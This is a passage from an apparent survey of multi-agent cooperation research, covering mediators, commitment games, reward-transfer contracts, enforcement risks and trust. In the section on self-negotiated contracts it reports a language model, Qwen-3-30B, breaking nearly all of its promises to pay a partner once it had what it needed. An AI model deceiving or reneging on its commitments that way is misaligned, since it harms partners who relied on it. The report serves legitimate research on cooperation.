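Agents can delegate their actions to a third party, called a mediator, instead of reading each other's code. The mediator acts for every agent that delegates, following a plan that depends on who has delegated. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) traces delegation and binding announcements back to work from 1978 and 1981. Monderer and Tennenholtz returned to the idea in 2006, looking for strong equilibria, in which no group of agents can gain by deviating together.

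In the running example, the mediator can cooperate for both agents if both delegate and defect for an agent that delegates alone. This produces the same payoffs as the conditional rule, but only the mediator needs to know who has committed. Joining is worthwhile because two conditions hold:

- If the partner delegates, delegating pays at least as much as staying out (2 against 1).
- If the partner stays out and defects, delegating is no worse than acting alone (1 against 1).

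A mediator that maximizes only the total reward can violate both. When one agent delegates and the other defects, the total is 3 if the mediator cooperates on the delegator's behalf and 2 if it defects. The mediator would therefore cooperate, leaving the delegator with 0, and both agents would learn not to delegate.

*Improving social welfare while preserving autonomy via a Pareto mediator* (McAleer and colleagues, 2021) and *Mediated multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Ivanov and colleagues, 2023) both train neural networks as mediators. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), self-interested agents in both can follow the mediator or act for themselves, and the mediator is trained to raise total welfare under constraints meant to leave no agent a reason to deviate. Zhu and colleagues object that this still relies on a central,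 altruistic third party and may fail where individual and collective interests clash sharply. CoopEval has also tested mediators, among other mechanisms, with language-model agents.

### Propose, commit, act

Zhu and colleagues designed the Markov Commitment Game to do without a mediator that makes decisions. The environment only enforces what the agents have agreed. Every step of the game has three stages:

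1. **Propose.** Each agent announces the action it would take in the current state.
2. **Commit or decline.** Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. **Act.** If every agent has committed, the environment carries out the proposals. If any agent has declined, each chooses its action freely.

An agent has a separate policy for each stage. It has to reveal only its proposal for the current step, not any of these policies.

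The study's Prisoner's Dilemma uses the running example's payoffs minus 3, so the running example's numbers apply here. Zhu and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, both agents propose to cooperate, accept only if the partner proposes the same, and defect if there is no agreement. An agent that proposes defection is refused, and it gets at most 1 instead of 2. An agent that declines its partner's proposal also gets at most 1.

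In an earlier scheme, from *Learning to resolve alliance dilemmas in many-player zero-sum games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020), each agent proposed a plan for the whole group, and the plan became binding only if all the proposals were identical. This makes agreement hard to reach by chance. If five agents with two actions each propose at random, all five propose full cooperation about once in 34 million tries. In a Markov Commitment Game, five such agents that propose and accept at random agree on full cooperation once in 1,024 tries.

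### Learning through the partner's decision

After succeeding at random, an agent must still learn which proposals its partners will accept. Suppose that an agent in the running example always commits, and that its partner proposes cooperation but accepts an offer to cooperate 30% of the time and a proposal to defect 10% of the time. If talks fail, both defect. Proposing defection earns the agent an average of 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, and proposing cooperation earns it 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. Cooperation is the better proposal because the partner accepts it more often, even though the deal itself is worth less to the agent.

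An ordinary learner has to discover this by trial and error. In differentiable commitment learning (DCL), the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, the agent calculates how its proposal affects its partners' decisions. The main part of the update to its proposal policy φᵢ is

E[ Q ( ∇ log φᵢ(mᵢ | s) + Σⱼ ∇ log ψⱼ(cⱼ | s, **m**) ) ]

where mᵢ is the agent's proposal, **m** is the set of all proposals, ψⱼ is agent j's commitment policy and cⱼ is its decision. Q is the agent's expected return from the actions that the group ends up taking. The sum over j carries the effect of the proposal on everyone's decision to commit. A further term covers cases where a single agent's decision determines whether there is a deal. It multiplies what the deal would add to the proposer's return by the proposal's effect on that decision. Since a yes-or-no decision has no slope, DCL replaces it with a smooth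 approximation during training.

LIO also calculates an agent's influence on its partner, but through the partner's next learning update. DCL uses only the partner's upcoming decision, so the benefit of a good proposal appears in the same step. DCL needs access to the partners' policies or an estimate of them, and Zhu and colleagues tested it with each.

### Escaping mutual defection

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in these games. If one agent always proposes to defect and defects when there is no deal, its partner gains nothing by offering cooperation. This equilibrium is easier to escape than the one in the stag hunt, where cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than a third of the time. If the partner uses the conditional rule with probability p and otherwise defects, an agent averages 1 + p by adopting the rule and 1 by defecting. The rule is therefore better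 whenever p is above 0, but its advantage is only p, which a learner may not detect when p is close to 0.

To help agents out of this trap, Zhu and colleagues add an incentive-compatibility constraint:

E[Qⱼ(s, **m**)] ≥ E[Qⱼ(s, **a**)] for every agent j

Here **a** is the set of actions the agents would take without a deal. On average, proposals should leave every agent at least as well off as it would be without a deal. DCL penalises an agent's proposal policy for any shortfall, whether its own or a partner's. An agent trained without this penalty might make worse offers, but its partners could still decline them.

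### How well it worked

Zhu and colleagues compared DCL with independent learners, Ivanov's mediator and a contract method called MOCA, running each 10 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DCL agents learned to cooperate, reaching the best total of 4 in the running example's units. The version that estimated partners' policies also reached 4, after larger swings. Independent learners and MOCA settled on mutual defection, for a total of 2. The unconstrained mediator came second, and the constrained one never settled. That ranking is surprising if the constraints are what make delegation worthwhile. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to poor value estimates and a training objective that kept shifting. They also say MOCA had no hand-picked set of contracts to choose from, so its failure is weak evidence against contracts.

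In the second game, two agents spent 16 steps on a line of four squares, with their homes at opposite ends. At each step, for each square an agent was away from home, its reward rose by 1 and the other agent's fell by 2. If both stayed home, both got 0, and if both advanced as far as they could, each lost 3 per step. Only DCL agents learned to stay home.

In another game, an agent can give up 1 so that its partner gets 2. No single-step deal benefits both, but if they take turns, each averages 0.5 per step. DCL agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several steps at a time. Without such a commitment, the agent that went first would have to trust the other to reciprocate.

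Zhu and colleagues also tested larger groups in a public goods game, where the environment multiplies contributions by 1.5 and shares them out. They report that DCL scales well, with agreement rates above 99%. The totals are less impressive compared with what full contribution would have produced. The fourth column below is calculated assuming that each agent contributes 0 or 1 and receives an equal share.

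| Agents | Agreement rate | Total reward | Total if all contributed | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 | 32 |

With five agents, the total is almost exactly what four contributors would produce. Each contributor would get 1.5 × 4/5 − 1 = 0.2, and the fifth agent would get 1.2 for contributing nothing. Everyone has a reason to sign, because even the contributors get more than 0. Four is the smallest number of contributors for which this is true. With ten agents the smallest number is seven, and the total corresponds to slightly more than seven contributors. The groups seem to have agreed on deals that let some agents free ride, which are unfair but not exploitative.

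The trained agents also declined deals in which they would cooperate while their partner defected, so a partner that always defected could not exploit them. However, they accepted deals in which they would defect while their partner cooperated.

### Who enforces the commitment

All these results assume that commitments hold. Kalai and colleagues leave open where the commitment devices would come from, and Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that whoever operates a device may have their own interests. Much of their evidence comes from blockchains, which are shared ledgers that can also run programs. Users commit by submitting transactions, and an operator decides the order in which they take effect. The operator can simulate the outcome, then insert its own trade just before or after a user's and take part of the profit at the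 user's expense, even though every program runs exactly as written.

An enforcer may also take bribes. If a mediator certifies which parameters an agent is running, the agent could pay it to certify false ones, and Sun and colleagues note that no single agent could prove the fraud. An attacker could also flood the network so that the mediator never receives a rival's commitment. In the running example, if a commitment is lost, both agents fall back on defection and miss the gains from cooperation, but neither is exploited. A forged commitment is worse, because an agent following the conditional rule would then cooperate with a defector.

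One remedy is a cryptographic proof that a program ran as promised. According to Sun and colleagues, in 2023 such proofs could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, but made them 10 to 20 times slower. A remedy that needs less computation is to take a deposit and confiscate it after a breach. If breaking a promise gains g and the enforcer detects it with probability d, the deposit has to be larger than g/d. A defector in the running example gains 1, so with a 50% chance of detection the deposit has to exceed 2. If one round in a thousand has stakes a thousand times higher, that deposit is too small to deter defection in that round. Sun and colleagues mention losses of $20 million from an attack on commitments with such uneven payoffs.

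Secure hardware is a third option. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes processors with an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. These processors can prove to outsiders which program is running there. On recent NVIDIA chips, this slows a program by no more than 7%. But researchers have broken the isolation of such hardware by measuring timing and memory use.

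The same hardware lets an agent commit to forgetting information. This could help a worker in the Escape Room that is wary of revealing its lowest price. Inside the isolated area, a copy of the payer's program could read the price, decide whether a deal is possible, and delete the price if it is not. The payer would then not keep the price when no deal is possible, but when one is, it could still use the price to set its offer.

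### Greedy demands and threats

An agent can use a commitment device to make demands as well as promises. Suppose one agent in the running example commits first to a lottery that gives it 2.45 on average and its partner 1.1, and to defecting if the partner refuses. The partner does best to accept, because refusing would give it 1. It is not exploited, but it gets only 0.1 of the 1.55 that the deal adds. If both commit to such demands at the same time, the demands are incompatible and each gets 1. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to commit first, possibly by blocking each other's messages.

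A threat can leave its target worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose the payer in the Escape Room could fine the worker, as agents in Cleanup can fine each other, and committed to a fine of 2 unless the worker pulled the lever without payment. Pulling the lever lowers the worker's reward by 1, so the worker would pull it to avoid the larger fine and end with −1. It would have had 0 by staying put and learning alone, so its exploitation is 1. This outcome is acceptable under the commitment folk theorem, which sets the worker's minimum return at what a hostile opponent could force on it. Conditional commitments therefore rule out exploitation only where that minimum is at least as high as the return from learning alone.

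*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that threats may be harder to make credible than promises. A complex AI system's commitments may be hard to verify, and the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it, whereas both sides of a useful deal want to make their promises credible. A kidnapper, for example, cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable threat. The essay makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit threats better than they suit detailed agreements. A short program on a public ledger would be such a device, so the argument is less reassuring in settings where agents can easily commit this way.

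A designer can also limit what agents may commit to. Kalai and colleagues suggest sets of commitment devices that allow only efficient or fair outcomes. In a Markov Commitment Game, agents cannot commit to an action to take if talks fail, so a threat to punish a refusal is credible only if the agent would want to carry it out anyway.

### When the policy keeps changing

A commitment to one action does not constrain the policy that will choose the next one. In the Escape Room, a payer could make a binding offer of 2 in each episode, then stop making offers once the worker's policy had settled. The worker would be better protected than with LIO, because it would see before going to the lever that there was no offer. But it would still have to remember how to refuse. An agent that has received only good offers for thousands of episodes has not recently practiced declining bad ones, and its response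 to them may have changed as it learned other things.

Longer commitments reduce this risk and make turn-taking possible, but they also bind an agent to decisions it made when it knew less. An agent that commits to 100 steps has to carry out the last 97 even if it discovers after three that there is a better plan or that it is being exploited.

Agents could bind the policy itself, as they do in program equilibrium. Schlegel and Sun point out that an agent may change its code after others have inspected it. Secure hardware can prevent this by proving which parameters are in use, but an agent that keeps the same parameters has stopped learning. To keep learning, it would have to commit to a learning rule, and its partner would have to predict what policies that rule would produce. The essay on credibility adds that an agent could secretly set something up in its environment before opening itself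 to inspection.

Specifying actions in advance is also awkward in games such as Cleanup, where cooperation takes hundreds of moves and the right ones depend on where waste appears. Two agents could more easily agree on a payment for each piece of waste removed.

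## Contracts that transfer reward

A contract transfers reward between agents according to what they do, but leaves each agent free to choose its actions. In Cleanup, for example, the agent that picks apples could owe its partner a fixed amount for every piece of waste the partner removes. Both accept the terms before they act, so the payer cannot stop paying while the contract lasts. Mutual acceptance matters because cooperation often does not follow when one agent makes or promises payments on its own, even if the promise is binding.

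### Gifts and one-sided offers

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied agents that can give away some of their reward as they act. If an agent in the running example adds a gift of 0.5 to its action, its reward from the game and any gift from its partner stay the same, so it ends up 0.5 worse off. Giving nothing is therefore always better in a one-shot game. Wang and colleagues proved that gifting does not change such a game's pure equilibria, in which no agent randomises. Mutual defection therefore remains the only pure equilibrium in the running example.

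Gifts can still help learners reach a better equilibrium that already exists. In the stag hunt that Wang and colleagues used, two agents get 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging, but an agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. Gifts early in training offset some of this risk, and the agents more often learned to hunt together. In repeated games, gifts can also create new equilibria, because an agent can make its cooperation depend on receiving one.

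A binding offer is stronger than a gift because it can depend on what the partner does. In Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000), before play begins, each player can announce binding payments for any combination of actions without the others' approval. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1.

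If each player offers 2 for the other's cooperation, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the game that follows. But either player can do better by promising slightly more than 1 for each act of cooperation, including its own. Its partner still gains by cooperating, but the player itself now does best by defecting, which earns it almost 3 instead of 2. Jackson and Wilkie proved that definite offers can support an outcome between two players only if each gets at least what it could secure as the only one making offers. In this game that is 3 each, which is impossible because the players can never earn more than 4 together.

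In the running example, however, the condition is just met. An agent that pays its partner just over 1 to cooperate, and then defects, gets almost 3 − 1 = 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. Each agent can promise to pay 1.5 if it alone defects, and neither gains by changing its promise. But if a lone defector got 3.1 instead of 3, each agent could secure 2.1 by itself, and no pair of definite offers would support mutual cooperation.

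Binding offers can also make matters worse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with two drivers heading toward each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, they get 1 and 2. If the roles are reversed, they get 2 and 0, and if both go straight, each loses 10. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver will then always go straight, so the second has to swerve. Compared with swerving while the second goes straight, the first driver gains 1 and the second loses 2, and the 20 is never paid. According to *Game Manipulators* (2023), even someone outside the game can profit by signing binding contracts with the players for payments that depend on the outcome.

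### Giving the others a say

Geffner and colleagues consider two ways to prevent this. In one, all players vote after making their offers, and a single objection cancels every offer. In the other, players make small, capped pledges over many rounds, and pledging continues only while everyone agrees.

Suppose that a game's only equilibrium gives both players 0, while another outcome gives the first player 10 and the second −3. The first player pledges 1 toward that outcome in each of six rounds, until the outcome gives the first player 4 and the second 3. If either player departs from the plan, the other stops the pledging and plays the original equilibrium. Each pledge is capped so that it can't destroy that equilibrium on its own, which preserves the threat of returning to it.

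Geffner and colleagues proved that, with a small enough cap, such pledges can support any division of the best possible total that gives everyone more than the original equilibrium did. The proof requires that the original equilibrium persist under small changes in the payoffs, as most equilibria do. In the running example, the pledges could support 2 each, or 2.9 and 1.1. The proof does not show which division agents would reach, or whether learners would find any of them. Some inefficient equilibria can also remain.

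A simpler approach is to let agents sign or refuse a proposed contract. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) describes a scheme by Ellingsen and Paltseva in which players propose contracts, decide whether to sign them, and then play. This scheme always has efficient equilibria, unlike the one in which each player makes binding commitments unilaterally.

### A contract that anyone can veto

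Christoffersen and colleagues brought signed contracts to learning agents. Their contract θ assigns each agent a payment, positive or negative, for every combination of state s and actions **a**. While it is in force, the agents' rewards are

**R**′(s, **a**) = **R**(s, **a**) + θ(s, **a**), with Σᵢ θᵢ(s, **a**) = 0

The payments have to add up to zero, so a contract can move reward but cannot create it. This rules out the problem seen with large tokens in MATE, where agents could collect reward while doing nothing useful. An episode has three stages:

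1. One agent proposes a contract, which may include a payment due on signing.
2. Every agent accepts or refuses. A single refusal cancels the contract.
3. The agents play the game, with the changed rewards if all have accepted and the original ones otherwise.

In the running example, let the contract require any defector to pay the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
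|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more than defecting whatever the partner does, so it is the dominant action. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation dominant. The payment removes greed, because a lone defector gets less than 2, and it removes fear, because a cooperator whose partner defects gets more than 1. Both agents expect 2 if they sign and 1 if they refuse, so both have a reason to sign. If both cooperate, neither pays the other.

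An agent cannot break this contract, because the system adjusts its reward automatically. The agent can still defect, but it then has to give up some reward. Transfers can also lead agents to accept some deals they would otherwise refuse. For example, an agent would gain nothing by agreeing to clean for no reward, but it might accept if the apple-picker transferred reward to it for each piece of waste it cleaned up.

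### Why the proposer wants the best total

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, if agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts produces the highest possible total reward. The argument starts from the proposer's own interest. If W is the best possible total and Vⱼ is what agent j would get without a contract, the proposer can get at most

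W − Σⱼ Vⱼ

where the sum covers all the other agents. If the proposer tried to take more, at least one of them would get less than Vⱼ and would refuse.

The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that names the policies that maximise total reward and fines any agent that departs from them enough that it never gains by doing so. A payment on signing then transfers everyone else's gains to the proposer. A contract that led to a lower total could not give the proposer as much without leaving another agent below its outside option. The proposer therefore maximises the total, because it keeps whatever remains after the other agents receive the value of their outside options.

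No equilibrium can have the other agents refusing, even though they are indifferent between accepting and refusing. If they refused, the proposer could offer each of them a tiny extra amount, and they would accept. It could always do slightly better by making that amount smaller, so it would have no best offer, which an equilibrium requires.

The theorem requires full observation, because a contract cannot fine an agent for an undetected action. If each agent's deviation leads to a recognisably different next state, the contract can depend on the states alone. In Cleanup, though, a contract based only on the amount of waste could not make payments depend on which agent removed it. The agents Christoffersen and colleagues trained in Cleanup also observed only a few facts about the grid, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

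The contracts must also be able to punish every harmful deviation enough to deter it. If fines in the running example were capped at 0.8, a lone defector would still get 2.2, and cooperation would fail. But a contract with a separate payment for every state and combination of actions would be far too large for agents to learn in a game like Harvest.

Limiting proposals to one agent matters because, if several agents can propose at different times, one may steer the game to improve its position before another's turn. Christoffersen and colleagues construct a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first agent keeps the right to propose only as long as it cooperates and the second defects. In equilibrium, the agents keep doing this and receive a total of 3 per round, in the running example's units, when they could have received 4.

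Enforcement must also be reliable. A fine of 1.5 deters defection only if the system collects it more than two-thirds of the time. Making enforcement reliable raises the same problems as it does for commitments about actions.

### Who gets the gain

In the running example, W is 4 and the partner's outside option is 1, so the proposer can get 3. It proposes the fine of 1.5 and asks its partner to pay 1 for signing. Both cooperate and each get 2 from the game, and the payment leaves the proposer with 3 and its partner with 1. The contract adds 2 to their total, and the proposer gets all of it.

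This is unfair, but it is not exploitation by Chelărescu's measure, because the partner gets exactly what it would have received by learning alone. That comparison is especially suitable here, since a single veto returns the whole group to the game without contracts.

The partner has no margin for error, however. If it still explores, and defects in one round out of ten, it loses 0.5 each time and averages 0.95, less than the 1 it would get by refusing. The veto also protects the partner only to the extent that it can accurately estimate what it would get by refusing. An agent that signs every contract gets no new experience of playing without one, so its estimate can drift. If the estimate falls from 1 to 0.5, the agent will accept a contract that leaves it with 0.6.

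Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers, though this might reduce the total reward. In the running example, it doesn't. If the only permitted contract is a fine for defection, the proposer can't take more than 2. A limit is harder to set in a game where one agent cleans and the other picks apples, because the deal only works if some reward is transferred.

### Training agents to propose and sign

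An ordinary learner may reject a good contract because the agents have not yet learned how to behave under it. If an apple-picker offers payment for cleaning before its partner has learned to clean, the offer brings no apples and looks worthless. To avoid this, Christoffersen and colleagues designed Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), which splits training into two phases.

In the first phase, which takes up most of the training, MOCA imposes randomly drawn contracts on the agents, who learn how to act under each one and how much reward to expect. In the second phase, MOCA freezes this behaviour and trains the agents to propose and accept contracts. To judge whether a proposal would pass, it samples two agents other than the proposer and uses their probabilities of accepting. This makes it easier for large groups to discover useful contracts, but it weakens the veto during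 training. With eight agents, a responder that would lose from the contract is sampled in only two of every seven draws, on average.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents, running each method five times. They compared MOCA with agents that learned separately, agents that could give gifts, agents that used contracts with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a single controller trained to maximise the group's total reward.

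- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose two-agent version is the running example, contracts reached the best total for all three group sizes. Separate learners and agents with gifts did far worse.
- In a public goods game, MOCA again did much better than separate learning. But ordinary learning with contracts did better still in larger groups, perhaps because good behaviour is simple there and early experience is a reliable guide.
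- In Cleanup and Harvest, MOCA matched or exceeded the single controller in almost every case, including some where ordinary learning with contracts failed. The exception was Harvest with two agents, which is hardly a dilemma, and where separate learners did best.
- In a traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 for each step of delay, and the cars in front of it lose 1. MOCA, ordinary learning with contracts and the single controller all did about equally well.

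The traffic game shows why commitments about actions can fail without transfers of reward. The best outcome requires the cars to slow down, which makes them worse off unless the ambulance gives them some of its reward. The cars would have no reason to accept a deal that only specified how everyone should drive.

The agents had a good deal of help in these experiments. The researchers had already chosen what each contract would reward or punish, so the agents only had to find the right value for a single number. In Harvest, that number was the penalty for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby. In Cleanup, it was the reward for each piece of waste cleaned up. MOCA did not have this help when it failed in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

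The published results also cover only group totals, which can hide a very uneven outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight agents, each gets 8 if all cooperate. If only some do, the cooperators get 0 and the defectors get 9. Seven defectors and one cooperator would earn 63 together, almost the same as the best total of 64. Contracts move reward between the agents without changing these totals, so the totals cannot show whether any agent was left worse off than it would have been alone.

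### The least transfer that works

Agents can also sign a single agreement before play to share their rewards, without describing the desired behaviour or specifying payments for particular actions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) asked how large a share of its own reward each agent can keep if cooperation is to become the dominant strategy.

In the running example, defecting adds 1 to an agent's own reward and takes 2 from its partner's. If each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, defecting gains it s and costs it 2(1 − s). Cooperation is better when

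2(1 − s) > s, or s < 2/3

Each agent therefore has to give away just over a third of its reward. If they share half, a lone defector and its partner both get 1.5, and the payoff table is the same as under the contract with a fine of 1.5. That contract is stricter than necessary, though the extra strictness gives learners a clearer signal.

How much reward agents must share depends on who affects whom. Suppose each agent's cooperation still lowers its own reward by 1 and adds 2 to the others' rewards, but the 2 is now divided equally among n − 1 partners. The most each agent can keep of its own reward is then 2/(n + 1), which is a third with five agents and 18% with ten. But if each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, every agent can keep two-thirds however large the group is, as long as it gives the rest to the agent whose cooperation benefits it. When influence weakens with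 distance, agents need to share only with those closest to them.

Willis and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest transfers for any one-shot social dilemma of this kind. Its running time roughly triples with each additional player, and reached 86 seconds for 17 players on a laptop. The algorithm needs a full table of payoffs, so it cannot handle games like Cleanup.

The method also leaves open how to divide the gains. In one example from Willis and colleagues, one player's rewards are three times as large as the other's. Even the smallest transfers that secure cooperation require the richer player to give up more reward than its partner needs as an incentive. If the partner receives the excess, the two end up equal, and the richer player may reasonably object. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the excess to a third party, called the lawyer, which would distribute it among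 the cooperators by an agreed rule.

An agent's beliefs can stop it from signing even a fair agreement. In the running example, an agent that defects without a contract earns 1 + 2p on average, where p is the probability that its partner cooperates, and this is more than 2 when p is above one half. Early in training, when partners still cooperate often, an agent may do better by refusing the contract and exploiting them. It gains from signing only after its partners have learned to defect, or if they would defect in response to its refusal.

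### Contracts that language models write

Language models can draft contracts in words instead of just choosing a number in a prewritten contract. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using CT-Bench, a two-player board game. Earlier work had extended reward contracts to the game Minecraft, but according to Wyse and colleagues, those contracts only modified a reward function.

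The players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips, which are used only for the green start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip; otherwise the score is 0. On 20 boards, both players can reach the goal without help. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs Red's help.

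In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can also break those promises. Before play, they could negotiate for up to eight turns over one of three kinds of contract:

- A coded chip contract lists the squares that each player will pay for, and the system transfers the chips automatically.
- A natural-language chip contract covers the same kind of deal, but another model reads the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether a move falls under it.
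- A coded points contract transfers up to 20 points from a player that reaches the goal to its partner.

Only the points contract moves final reward, as in the work of Christoffersen and colleagues. The chip contracts are closer to commitments about actions.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the Llama and Qwen families. They told each model to care only about its own score and paired it with a copy of itself. Most models played each board once under each contract, and no model carried experience between games. The table gives the average joint score as a share of the maximum. The last column covers a version in which players swap chips on the spot, so no one has to rely on a promise.

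| Contract | Players promise to pay later | Players swap chips at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Coded, chips | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Coded, points | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Natural language, chips | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The coded chip contract raised the joint score by 0.12 when players had to rely on promises, but by only 0.03 when they could swap chips immediately. This fits the idea that contracts help mainly by making later payments certain.

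On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded chip contract and 46% with a natural-language one. Players with natural-language contracts seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as if it were enough. Both kinds of chip contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips, so the players had to make further deals during the game. Those with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with coded ones. Vague wording does not seem to explain the low completion rate, because coverage was similar and the judging model made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves.

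### Deals between unequal players

On boards where only Blue needed help, coded chip contracts raised Blue's average score by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. Red had little reason to help on these terms, since it lost 5 points for each chip it gave away. Both players scored higher than they could have alone on none of these boards without a contract, 6% with coded chip contracts and 10% with points contracts. Blue scores 0 alone, so any finish is an improvement for it, and the difficulty was making the deal worthwhile for Red.

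The models often wrote very one-sided points contracts. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was to receive any points under the contract. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, while Blue was to receive nothing.

That contract is less harsh than it sounds. Suppose both players take six-move routes and Blue needs one of Red's chips. Red would score 70 alone. Under the deal, it gives up a chip but receives 18 points, finishing with 83. Blue saves a chip of its own and would finish with 75, so it keeps 57 after paying Red. The deal adds 13 to Red's score and 57 to Blue's, because the 20-point cap prevents Red from demanding more. Who pays is therefore a poor guide to who gains, and Blue is not exploited here.

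Red also benefited from speaking first and from knowing Blue's situation. It always opened the negotiation, and it obtained about 60% of the points even on boards where neither player had an advantage. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 on the unequal boards, Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's position, chips and best route, but only 5.1 when neither could. Red could demand more points for its help when it knew how badly Blue needed it.

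The clearest evidence about exploitation comes from games in which Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with a smaller model, Qwen-3-30B, on boards where each player needed the other. When there was no contract and Qwen moved first, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises to pay for a move, while Qwen kept 6 of its 102. Qwen used its partner's chips to reach the goal and then stopped helping.

| Average score, Qwen moving first | GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3-30B |
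|---|---|---|
| No contract | 3.2 | 51.5 |
| Coded, points | 3.9 | 34.6 |
| Natural language, chips | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Coded, chips | 48.5 | 65.2 |

Chelărescu's measure would show no exploitation in any of these rows, because GPT-4.1 would have scored 0 alone. But GPT-4.1 gave Qwen most of what Qwen needed to finish and got almost nothing back. The coded chip contract largely prevented this and left both players better off. The points contract did not, although it could give Qwen points for helping GPT-4.1 finish. Qwen still had to choose to hand over each chip, and the prospect of receiving points later did not make it do so.

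## Trust learned from a partner's behaviour

When no contract or commitment binds a partner, an agent can still judge it by its past behaviour. In the board game that tested self-negotiated contracts, for example, a partner that counted Qwen's broken promises could have stopped helping it early. Trust means relying on an estimate of how another agent will behave, at the risk of a loss if the estimate is wrong. It allows cooperation without an enforcer, but a partner that understands how the estimate is made can behave well until it is trusted and then exploit that trust.

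### Trust, prediction and reciprocity

The sociologist Diego Gambetta defines trust as the probability one agent assigns to another taking a particular action, before it can check whether the other has done so, when that action affects what the first agent should do. Di Rienzo, Frattolillo and colleagues (2024) start from this definition in *Developing Targeted Communication through a Trust Factor in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They measure trust as the share of a partner's actions that an agent predicts correctly. In a food-gathering game, their agent did much better when it relied on a partner with a high score than when it relied on one that often acted wrongly.

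The score works there because the partners have no reason to cheat. A partner that always betrays is perfectly predictable and would score 100%, but nobody should rely on it. Trusting a partner requires predicting that it will behave well and deciding to risk something on that prediction.

Reciprocity is a way of responding to what a partner has done, and some forms of it, such as tit-for-tat, don't involve estimating anything. The trust discussed here comes only from an agent's own dealings, whereas reputation is information about an agent's behaviour that reaches others who have not dealt with that agent.

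### When trusting pays

In a trust game, one agent (the truster) first decides whether to put something at risk. The other (the trustee) then decides whether to honour the investment or keep everything. The first number in each cell is the truster's reward.

| | Trustee honours | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Keep** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

If the trustee honours trust with probability q, the truster earns 10q on average by investing and 4 by keeping, so investing is better when q is above 0.4. In a single round, the trustee gets 20 by betraying and 10 by honouring, so a truster that expects betrayal keeps its 4.

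Repetition can change the trustee's choice. Suppose one betrayal ends trust for good. Honouring every time is at least as good as betraying now when

10/(1 − γ) ≥ 20 + 4γ/(1 − γ)

which holds when the discount factor γ is at least 0.625. If both agents know which round is last, the trustee has no reason to honour in that round. People seem to anticipate this. *The Trust-Building Game*, a 2025 paper on the subject, cites experiments in which trust rose over repeated rounds and then fell suddenly near the end, and *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) calls this the end-game effect.

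Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) generalise the truster's threshold in *Towards Machines that Trust*. In their game, the truster sends part of its money, which grows K-fold, and the trustee returns a share α of the result with probability p. The truster should send everything if αpK is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. In the game above, a stake of 4 comes back as 10, so αK is 2.5 and the threshold for p is again 0.4.

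### Whether learners come to trust

Nobandegani and colleagues also trained a truster that counted how often the trustee returned something. Over 20,000 rounds it learned to send everything or nothing, as the formula requires. But the trustee acted with fixed probabilities, so the experiment shows that a learner can recognise a trustworthy partner but doesn't test whether two learners will become trustworthy.

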